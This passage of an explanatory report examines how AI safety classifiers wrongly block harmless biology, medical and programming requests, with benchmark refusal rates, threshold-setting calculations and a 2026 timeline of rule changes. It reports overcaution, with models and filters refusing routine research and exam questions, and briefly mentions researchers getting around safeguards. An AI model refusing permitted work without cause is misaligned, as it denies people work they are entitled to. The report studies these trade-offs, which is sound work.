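A field can have a high block rate and still account for a minority of blocked users. If chemistry made up 1% of the Claude.ai conversations in the 2025 test and the classifiers blocked 3.4% of those, chemistry would account for only 0.034 of the 0.38 percentage points, or about 9% of the added refusals. Conversations on other subjects may be blocked partly because Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the topic.

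### Which errors a larger classifier can avoid

To keep costs down, Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small model may detect that a question concerns a toxic compound but fail to determine whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon.

The researchers tested this by comparing classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness. Larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both the MMLU and the GPQA chemistry questions. The researchers conclude that the errors mostly reflect the classifiers' limited capability, and that the rates should fall as models improve. This is reasonable, but the comparison fixed robustness at 20%, whereas the complete system stopped more than 95% of attacks. A larger classifier might have a smaller advantage at the stricter thresholds that a real product needs.

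A classifier that cannot interpret the science may rely on vocabulary instead. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the accompanying data. Nearly all the combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so a refused task in this set was probably legitimate. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", which the hazardous tasks were written to avoid. The agents would presumably refuse openly dangerous requests more often than routine ones.

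Wintermute and colleagues also report that combinations with high refusal rates on routine tasks had high refusal rates on hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91). They take this as a sign that something in the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. This is weaker evidence, because a provider that is stricter about everything would produce the same correlation.

Refusals also depend on the type of task, not just the vocabulary. *RefusalBench* includes 47 requests for protein-design work on human proteins with no known biosecurity concern. Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 34% of requests to design a protein that binds to a target, and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Since all the targets were harmless, the difference comes from the task. A misuse expert might well rank those tasks in the same order of concern, but the refusals still block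 researchers designing harmless enzymes.

### When the wording does not reveal the intent

Even a classifier with an expert's knowledge of biology could not settle every case, because some research is dual-use. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of a snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. One of Wintermute and colleagues' routine tasks is to propose short proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development, and the word "toxin" alone could trigger a filter.

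If a researcher and an attacker send exactly the same text, a classifier that reads only the text gives both the same score. On such requests, the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, so a threshold that stops 95% of the attackers' requests also stops 95% of the researchers'. More training data or a larger classifier cannot separate the two groups. The developer needs other information, such as who the user is or what the rest of the project looks like.

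Anthropic faced this problem with several accounts in 2026. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing The New York Times, describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal for modifying the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not determine whether these users meant harm. It closed the accounts because the users combined sensitive research with efforts to hide their location and purpose.

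A classifier that reads one request at a time cannot use concealment as evidence. Concealment is also ambiguous, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has an ordinary reason to hide their location, and a scientist whose harmless questions keep triggering a filter has a reason to describe the work vaguely.

### How often models refuse biology work

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) put 144 harmless biology questions to 52 models, ten times each. Most models refused fewer than 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 21.3%. Their refusals clustered in topics close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, such as general or widely known facts about a risky subject. The Claude models also refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which tended to refuse only practical ones.

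Two other benchmarks found much higher rates, even for the same model.

| Benchmark | Harmless items | Range across models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | 144 questions | about 0% to 23.7% | about 2% or less |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 research tasks for agents | 7% to 74% | 44% |
| *RefusalBench* | 47 protein-design requests | 0% to 91.5% | 57.9% |

Refusal rates probably differ between the sets because Marshall and colleagues' harmless items are mostly short, conceptual questions, while the other two sets ask for analyses, designs and protocols. A student who asks GPT-5.5 about viruses would hardly ever be refused, but a protein engineer might be refused on half of their requests.

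The number of false positives measured also depends on how the prompts are labelled. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a cautious developer could defend some of the refusals. Marshall and colleagues' labels could instead hide false positives. Their benchmark also contains 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, and 149 of these cover research that the team would open to vetted scientists. If a virologist asks one of these 149 questions for a legitimate project, a block still counts as correct.

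### Did the model refuse, or a classifier?

Wintermute and colleagues separated filter refusals from model refusals by looking for the standard messages that each provider's filter returns. Most refusals came from the filters. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%.

Removing the filter wouldn't necessarily lower the rate to 4%, because we can't see how the model would have responded to the requests the filter blocked. The researchers also asked the models to judge whether someone should carry out each task. GPT-5.5's filter again blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and this time the model rejected another 20%. Asking a model to judge a task invites suspicion, so the true figure for ordinary requests is probably lower.

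*RefusalBench* does not separate filter blocks from the model's own refusals for Claude, but its results suggest that a filter was involved. The same reason code accompanied 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals. Changing the system prompt moved their refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models in that test. A separate classifier would be less sensitive to the system prompt than a chat model.

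A third study, *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), asked language models to screen protein sequences for danger, which is itself a safety task. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no verdict on 37 of 100 harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave none on 18. *BioFirewall* treats these as refusals but does not establish whether the model or a classifier refused. A classifier is the more likely cause for Opus, because in an earlier run the researchers recorded the Opus requests as blocked by the provider's usage-policy filter. They made each call only once, and the 95% intervals for these refusal rates are about 28% to 47% for Sonnet and 12% to 27% for Opus.

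Opus gave no verdict on 71 of 100 stand-ins for toxins, four times its rate on harmless sequences, while Sonnet gave none on 57, only about one and a half times its own rate on harmless sequences. A small classifier built on a model of protein sequences caught 63 of the 100 stand-ins and wrongly flagged one harmless sequence. The specialised classifier had a far better trade-off between detection and false positives than the general-purpose models, at least on this narrow task.

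### Medical questions on Fable 5

A broad rule can block questions in neighbouring subjects, as Claude Fable 5's original biology rule did. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model through the API in the weeks before Anthropic narrowed that rule, and the blocked questions received no fallback answer.

| Test | Blocked or refused by Fable 5 |
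|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text version (specialist exams) | 12.4% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 99.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused between 0% and 0.4% of the questions on the same four tests. The blocked questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 did not answer correctly, mostly because of refusals, the other three models all got 215 right.

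Blocks were most common on basic science questions. About 92% of the blocked MedQA questions came from Step 1, the part of the US licensing exam that covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology. Based on the published counts, Fable 5 refused an estimated 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the more clinical ones. The rates were similar, at 29% and 4%, on a separate set of specialist questions with images, which has its own labels.

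The refusals on RareBench are harder to explain. The researchers suspected that their prompt, which cast the model as a clinical decision system, might have caused them, so they resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases with a neutral prompt. Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It refused 99.7% of the cases in a subset dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only 49% in a subset where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues report these subset rates as results from the original prompt, but the rates fit only the second run, since Fable 5 had answered almost nothing in the first.

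Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible, because routine diagnosis is so unlike the misuse the company had described. Anthropic later said it had launched with almost all biology blocked, which makes the classifier the likely cause. But such a broad block doesn't explain why about 70% of basic-science exam questions got through while nearly every case of a metabolic disorder was stopped. In one subset, Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused another.

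Exam questions and individual complaints do not show how often classifiers block working biologists. A survey could ask a representative sample of biologists how often they are blocked and what they do next. It would need to distinguish those who rephrase from those who switch to another model, since those who switch no longer appear in the developer's own figures.

### Security work and routine debugging

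Computer security has the same ambiguity as biology. To fix a program that crashes on malformed input, a programmer first has to reproduce the crash and find the faulty code, and so does someone who wants to exploit the fault. That overlap may be why the cybersecurity classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026 flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The probe Google selected flagged legitimate security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. But if security questions made up 1% of harmless coding traffic, they would account for only about 9% of the blocks, and ordinary programmers would receive the rest. In the chemistry example above, chemists also made up 1% of traffic but received 63% of the blocks.

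A developer who only counts complaints about a coding product would therefore hear mostly from ordinary programmers, even though each security specialist is blocked more often. The chemistry and coding figures come from different companies' classifiers, so comparing them shows how the burden can differ but doesn't measure the difference on any one product.

### Does the cost of a miss justify the higher rate?

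The fields with the most false positives are also those where a missed harmful request could do the most damage. Anthropic gives this reason for its broad biology rule. It says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else. It also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If one successful attack could kill a very large number of people, wrongly blocking thousands of questions might be justified to prevent it. Anthropic adds that the alternative to a broad rule was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

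Marshall and colleagues found some support for a trade-off. The models that refused dangerous prompts most often also refused harmless ones most often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate for both, including 96.4% of dangerous prompts. But every model that refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts was a Claude model, so the results can't show whether that level of safety requires so many false positives or whether one company's methods produce them.

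Between May and July 2026, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its refusal rate on harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, the provider's filter went from producing none of Gemini's refusals to producing nearly all of them. So a filter can stop many more dangerous requests and still let through almost all the harmless questions in this set, though Gemini still answered about a quarter of the dangerous prompts.

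Blocking can also become stricter when the danger hasn't increased. In *RefusalBench*, refusals of harmless protein-design requests rose from 33.3% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6% on Opus 4.7. Both models refused every request in the highest-risk group, so the benchmark could not show a gain in safety. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic had judged the newer model's biological risk to be effectively unchanged.

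The benefit of a strict rule also depends on what other models will answer. The most permissive model in Marshall and colleagues' study answered 95% of the prompts that they think a model should refuse. For the information those prompts request, a strict filter on Claude inconveniences scientists and keeps little from anyone else. Anthropic's argument is stronger for help that only the most capable models can give, such as troubleshooting a difficult experiment, which is also the help professional biologists most want. It is much weaker for diagnosing phenylketonuria, which hospitals routinely test newborns for and which is one of the metabolic disorders that Fable 5 refused to discuss.

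## How do developers choose the threshold?

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers can set a limit on false positives and catch as much misuse as that limit allows, or they can weigh the harm of blocking a harmless request against the harm of missing a harmful one. Anthropic's research papers use the first method, but its public explanations of why Fable 5 is so strict use the second.

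### The trade-off curve

The table shows three invented thresholds for one classifier that receives ten million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 30 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.05% | 10 | 5,000 |
| Low | 97% | 0.5% | 3 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 20 more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or 200 for each extra catch. Lowering it from medium to low catches only seven more and blocks another 45,000, or about 6,400 for each. The ratio rises because the obvious harmful requests have the highest scores, and the remaining ones have scores similar to those of many harmless requests.

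Researchers plot this trade-off as a curve, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The curve starts where the classifier flags nothing and both rates are zero, and ends where the classifier flags everything and both are 100%. For a good classifier, it climbs steeply and then flattens. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the same curve, while a better classifier has a higher curve and catches more misuse at the same FPR.

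The curve depends only on how the classifier ranks requests. If a developer halved every score and the threshold, the classifier would flag the same requests. Thresholds of 0.5 on two different classifiers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Setting a budget for false positives

Sharma and colleagues chose one threshold for the input classifier and one for the output classifier. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most disguised attacks while the whole system stayed within three limits. Two limits applied to WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT conversations, and the third applied to the borderline prompts of OR-Bench.

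| Test set | Limit |
|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with several turns | FPR at most 0.5 points above the unguarded model's |
| WildChat, single questions | FPR of at most 5% |
| OR-Bench | FPR at most 5 points above the unguarded model's |

The two classifiers share one limit on false positives. If the input classifier wrongly blocks 0.3% of the longer conversations, the output classifier can wrongly block only another 0.2%. The best combination of thresholds allows false positives from whichever classifier catches more attacks for each one.

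The 5% limit for single questions looks ten times as high as the limit for longer conversations, but the paper does not describe it as an increase over the unguarded model, so the chat model's own refusals may count toward the 5%. One limit can also make the others irrelevant, since a system that has reached 0.5 points on longer conversations may still be far below 5 points on OR-Bench. The finished system added 0.38 points on Claude.ai, slightly less than the strictest limit, so the developers may have chosen the thresholds to meet that limit.

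Cunningham and colleagues later used a single, tighter limit for several of their classifiers, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. For the first stage of their two-stage system without a probe, they instead set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go on to the second stage. Setting the threshold this way for a classifier that blocks users would produce something like Sharma and colleagues' prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic.

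A false positive budget is easy to apply because the developer can check it on mostly harmless text, without knowing how common misuse is or how much damage it would do. It also allows fair comparisons between classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues set a linear probe and two separate classifiers to the same 0.1% budget on WildChat before comparing how many attacks each one missed.

But a limit on the average false positive rate does not control who gets blocked. In that comparison, the probe nearly matched the better of the two classifiers at stopping attacks but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A developer who looked only at WildChat would have thought their false positive rates were equal. Adding a separate limit for scientific questions would fix this, like the one Sharma and colleagues added for OR-Bench.

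The method also gives no reason to prefer a limit of 0.1% to one of 0.01% or 1%. Any limit implies a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, even if nobody states it. In the invented example, a limit of 0.05% leads to the medium threshold, which is the best of the three only if missing a harmful request is between 200 and about 6,400 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

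### Weighing the two kinds of error

The second method starts from those costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_FN the cost of answering a harmful one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP. Answering it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of answering is p × C_FN. The developer should block when answering costs more:

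p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives

p × (C_FN + C_FP) > C_FP

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block only requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold falls to about 1%. If it is 100,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 100,001, and the developer should block a request with a 0.001% chance of being harmful, even though about 99,999 of every 100,000 such requests would be harmless.

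A developer can use the same reasoning to choose a threshold from the invented table. The figures below give the total harm at each threshold, counting one wrong block as one unit.

| Cost of one miss | High threshold | Medium threshold | Low threshold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong blocks | 4,000 | 6,000 | 50,300 | High |
| 1,000 wrong blocks | 31,000 | 15,000 | 53,000 | Medium |
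| 100,000 wrong blocks | 3,001,000 | 1,005,000 | 350,000 | Low |

The best threshold depends as much on how common harmful requests are as on how much damage each miss does. If only one of the ten million requests were harmful instead of 100, and a miss were as bad as 100,000 wrong blocks, the totals would match those in the middle row and the medium threshold would do the least harm. Overestimating the number of attackers a hundredfold therefore has the same effect on the choice of threshold as overestimating the damage a hundredfold.

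If 100 of ten million requests are harmful, and answering a harmful request is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a developer without a classifier would be almost indifferent between answering everything and blocking everything. Either choice would be about as bad as blocking ten million harmless requests. A classifier helps here by identifying requests that are safer than average, which the developer can then answer.

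### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. In June 2026, it explained that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get past its cybersecurity classifiers. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that it would block more harmless requests.

Anthropic's diagrams order requests from most to least dangerous: clearly harmful requests, ambiguous or dual-use requests (such as looking for vulnerabilities in software), the safety margin, and clearly harmless requests. Fable 5 blocked the first three groups at launch. The safety margin therefore included only some of the harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked. A security engineer's legitimate request to look for vulnerabilities, for example, was blocked as part of the dual-use group.

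Anthropic has not published the width of the margin as a score, a false-positive rate or a relative weighting of false positives and false negatives. The width may also depend on more than the threshold. To narrow the biology margin, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and then retrained the classifier, so at least some of that margin came from the rules and training data. Users can't tell whether a margin comes from these or from the threshold, but changing a threshold takes far less work than retraining.

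The margin also protects against attackers who reword requests to make them look safer. The cost formula leaves this out because it treats the probability of harm as fixed. According to Anthropic, many such attempts get answers only slightly beyond what the classifier normally allows. If the classifier already blocks a band of harmless requests, those answers fall within the band and are not dangerous. The extra false positives therefore add protection even if no request in the band is harmful in itself.

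A miss can also harm the developer far more than the public. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, the miss did almost no harm to the public. But Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks. Developers who expect such consequences have a reason to block more than the danger alone would justify.

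### Why the same company uses narrow and broad classifiers

The harm from a miss depends on how much the model's answer would help an attacker. Suppose a question about the shells of viruses has a 0.01% chance of coming from someone who wants to build a weapon. If the model is weak and adds little to a textbook, a miss might be 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block. The threshold would then be about 0.1%, and the classifier should allow the question. If the model could guide someone through building the weapon, a miss might be 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block. The threshold would then be 0.001%, and the classifier should block the same question.

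Anthropic's choices follow this pattern. Its earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. According to the Fable 5 launch announcement, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Claude Opus 5 came out later but answers biology questions itself, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

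Part of the evidence that Fable 5 is more dangerous comes from an exercise in Anthropic's system card. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. They used Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists produced better plans than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

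This suggests that the model can replace some specialist knowledge, which is a good reason to give more weight to a miss. It doesn't show how much more. There were only six teams, the time saved is an estimate, and the teams were planning a defence on paper. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

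When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model can answer it instead. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than a refusal, so a wrong block does less harm to the user. If fallback halves that harm, the threshold should also fall by about half. But attackers get the weaker model's answer too, so a block prevents only the extra damage that the stronger model's answer would allow. For most textbook questions, that extra damage is close to zero.

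When a miss could do more harm, false positives don't have to increase, because the developer can also change which requests it allows. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more skilled at cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now look for vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them.

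### How reliable are the costs?

The formula is sound, but its inputs are mostly guesses. Suppose a wrong block wastes five minutes of a user's time. If one missed request raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in a million, the expected loss is one life, or perhaps 40 years of life. That is as much time as about 4.2 million wrong blocks take, so the threshold would be about 0.00002%. If the increase is only one in a billion, a miss equals about 4,200 wrong blocks and the threshold is about 0.02%. Nobody can measure which estimate is right, and the resulting thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

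The harm from a wrong block is uncertain too. Developers can count flags and complaints, but they can't easily count experiments that started late or ideas that a scientist dropped. Anthropic regards biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good. Its protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, with strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. If other laboratories would gain even a fraction of that, a wrongly blocked drug designer loses far more than five minutes.

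A single value for C_FP treats every false positive as equally harmful. But a pupil who gets a weaker model's answer about cell division loses almost nothing, while a researcher may lose the capability that made the stronger model worth using. The formula can handle different values, but the classifier would then have to estimate how valuable a request is as well as how dangerous, and in biology the same requests often score high on both.

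Blocks can also reduce what outsiders know about a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The classifiers were only part of the problem, since some organisations also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep data for 30 days. Public evaluations help people decide which models to trust, and a count of blocked users does not measure the harm from losing those evaluations.

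Some blocked users will move to a model with weaker safeguards. The developer loses customers when harmless users leave, and those users may get worse answers. It also can no longer watch for patterns of suspicious requests from attackers who leave. Both effects weaken the case for a low threshold, but neither appears in the developer's flag rate.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula also requires the probability that a request is harmful. A classifier's score can be used as that probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. For example, one in 100,000 requests with a score of 0.001% should be harmful. Calibration is difficult because harmful examples make up a far larger share of training data than of live traffic.

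Suppose half the training examples are harmful, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them. To convert its score s to a probability on live traffic with prevalence π, the developer has to adjust the odds:

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a request that scores 50% has a 0.001% chance of being harmful, and even one that scores 99% has only about a 0.1% chance. Flagging every score above 50% is therefore the right policy for a developer who believes that a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block. Developers who use this threshold may mistakenly think they are blocking requests that are probably harmful.

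The correction works only if harmful and harmless requests in live traffic resemble those in the training data, and much of the training data for Anthropic's classifiers is synthetic. Some design choices also move the score further from a true probability. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' final system adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the second classifier's. This sum can rank requests very well even if it doesn't match how often requests with a given score are actually harmful.

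It is close to impossible to check directly whether a classifier's scores match the true probability of harm when that probability is very low. To find ten harmful requests among those with a true probability of 0.001%, reviewers would have to read about a million requests, and they would disagree about some. A false-positive budget avoids this problem because it only requires the classifier to rank requests well by how likely they are to be harmful. That is a strong practical reason for Anthropic's researchers to have used budgets, even if the company justifies its strictness by the harm a catastrophe would cause.

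### Can a developer find the right threshold by trial?

For ordinary harms, a developer can start with a guess and correct it. If a filter for insults lets too many through, users complain and the developer lowers the threshold. This doesn't work for catastrophic attacks, because a threshold that is too high may produce no visible harm for years, and the first clear evidence of the mistake could be an attack.

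Wrongly blocking a request is much easier to observe and reverse than wrongly allowing one. This is a good reason to launch with a low threshold and raise it as evidence comes in, and Anthropic presented its plan this way. At launch, it told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline as testing continued.

The argument supports that order of events better than it supports any particular threshold. It would justify blocking all biology, chemistry, programming and any other subject in which someone can imagine a catastrophe. Years without an attack wouldn't settle the matter either, because the classifier may have worked or nobody capable may have been trying. A developer who relies on this argument therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to raise the threshold.

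Developers can gather some of that evidence without risking a disaster. They can pay people to attack the classifier, measure how much a model helps experts in controlled exercises, and open restricted subjects to vetted users first. These methods don't reveal the true probability of an attack, but they can show that blocking a certain kind of question protects nobody. If developers find that a weaker model answers such questions equally well, they can stop blocking them without estimating how many people a weapon might kill.

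### Thresholds that customers set

For less extreme harms, some companies let the businesses that build on their models choose the threshold. Documentation from Google, Microsoft and Amazon in 2025 described adjustable thresholds for their filters on content such as hate, sexual material and violence.

| Filter | What it grades | What the customer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | Probability that content is harmful | Block at low, medium or high probability and above, or turn the filter off |
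| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Severity of the content | Block at low, medium or high severity and above |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence that content is harmful | A low, medium or high filter strength, or none |

The setting labels can mislead customers who switch between Google's and Amazon's filters. Blocking only at "high" is Google's most permissive setting short of turning the filter off, while "high" strength is Amazon's strictest. Amazon also let customers record detections without blocking anything, so a small business could run a form of shadow deployment itself.

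Google's and Microsoft's filters also measure different parts of the expected harm from answering a request, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Google warned in its documentation that its filter uses probability alone, so content with a low probability of harm can pass even if the harm would be severe. Microsoft's filter grades severity, which is closer to what matters when there is little doubt about what the content is. Neither scale would work well by itself for biological weapons, where the probability of harm is very low and the severity very high.

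Letting customers choose the threshold makes sense when they suffer most of the harm from both false positives and false negatives. A publisher of crime novels loses work if a filter blocks every murder scene, and a children's game loses its players' trust if violent text gets through. One threshold could not suit both, and each business knows better than Google or Amazon how much each error would hurt it.

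With weapons, wrong blocks would harm the customer, while an attack would harm strangers. Even a responsible business would tend to set the threshold too high, because it would notice every blocked employee but probably never learn of a miss. The cloud companies also kept some decisions. Google did not let customers switch off its protections against material that endangers children, and Microsoft required approval before a customer could turn its filters off completely.

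## How have user complaints changed what is blocked?

Anthropic changed the blocking rules for Claude Fable 5 and its successor four times in the twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch. Complaints clearly caused one change, the reversal of a hidden restriction. They probably sped up two others, which narrowed the rules on biology and cybersecurity. The remaining change made blocking stricter after researchers found a way around the classifiers.

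| Date in 2026 | What happened | Likely effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad blocks on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Many blocks in those fields |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make its hidden limits on AI-development requests visible | More flags, but users can see them |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model because of US export controls | Nobody can use it |
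| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More blocks in ordinary programming |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces narrower biology rules | Far fewer blocks on everyday health and school questions |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches and may look for software vulnerabilities | Fewer blocks in programming |

### The first three days

At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and acknowledged that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. Claburn found that users filed many bug reports within about a day. One concerned a security architect's résumé, and another asked Anthropic to allow software for managing non-research laboratories. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that the word "cancer" was flagged. Developments Today relayed a second-hand report that RNA sequencing data from sheep was blocked.

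The most carefully described complaint came from Mike Famulare, the scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling who saw a flag on the first turn of almost every session. According to Claburn, even a session in which he typed only "hello!" switched to Opus 4.8 before the model had read any files or used any tools. His project files therefore can't have been the cause, and text that the app loads for everyone would have affected every user. Instructions saved on his account are a likelier trigger, since a disease modeller's could easily mention pathogens, but Claburn's report does not establish the cause.

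The fastest change followed complaints about the hidden limits on requests for help building advanced AI models. According to Understanding AI, the outcry began with a statement on page 13 of the 319-page system card, which covers the model's capabilities and safety tests. Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models, called losing access in this way appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly, Goldman reports.

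On 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the limits visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Anthropic later revised the system card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The complaints changed how the company enforced the restriction but did not remove it. In autumn 2026, Fable 5 still used this fallback for a narrow set of AI-development tasks, including infrastructure for training a model across many machines.

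### A stricter classifier in July

Anthropic worked with the US government to train the July classifier to block the Amazon researchers' workaround, which had led the government to impose export controls. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also caused the extra flags on harmless programming.

The company released this stricter classifier 19 days after the government's order. It took 59 days from launch to announce narrower biology rules, even though complaints about biology began almost immediately. One reason is that the order had taken the model offline, while wrongly blocked users could still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Blocking one known technique is also easier if the developer accepts extra false positives, whereas narrowing a rule requires the classifier to separate harmless biology from dangerous biology without missing more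 of the dangerous kind.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, its biology rules were still broad, and the complaints resumed. NDTV Profit (2026) collected posts about blocked questions on mitochondria, unsolved problems in cancer research and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions. The notice users saw called the safeguards "intentionally broad right now" and warned that safe work might trigger them.

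Many posts described these blocks as refusals, but at least one user who asked about mitochondria received a basic answer along with the notice, which is consistent with a fallback to a weaker model. The screenshots are still good evidence of false positives, but they can make the loss to the user look greater than it was. A fallback matters little for a school question about mitochondria, but much more for an open problem in cancer research, where the stronger model might have given a better answer.

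### How the biology rules changed in August

For the August revision, Anthropic spent several weeks on the classifier's new constitution and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on it. After the revision, Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give clinicians more help. Dual-use requests still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

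Anthropic made the change in its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. Until those were updated, a hospital using Fable 5 through another company's cloud could still have seen blocks on questions that Anthropic's own app already answered. Complaints from that period could therefore be about either the old rules or the new ones.

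It is hard to tell how much the complaints contributed. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, so it would probably have narrowed the rules anyway. It also had evidence besides the complaints, because from launch it required business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives.

Complaints may have influenced which blocks Anthropic removed first. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the over-blocking had become "a running joke", and a block on a school question is much easier to ridicule than one on an enzyme design. The August change fixed many of the blocks that embarrassed Anthropic most, but left the ones that most hindered professional biologists. But school questions are also the least dangerous, so a developer that ignored public opinion might have started with them too.

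### What does an 85% reduction mean?

Anthropic reported in August that biology fallbacks had fallen by 85%. Errors may not have fallen with them, because a classifier could also produce fewer fallbacks by missing more of what it should block. Suppose the launch classifier blocks all 1,000 biology requests in a test, of which 100 are dual-use and 900 are harmless. The table compares three hypothetical replacements for that classifier.

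| Classifier | Dual-use requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| More precise | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| More permissive | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Random | 15 | 135 | 150 |

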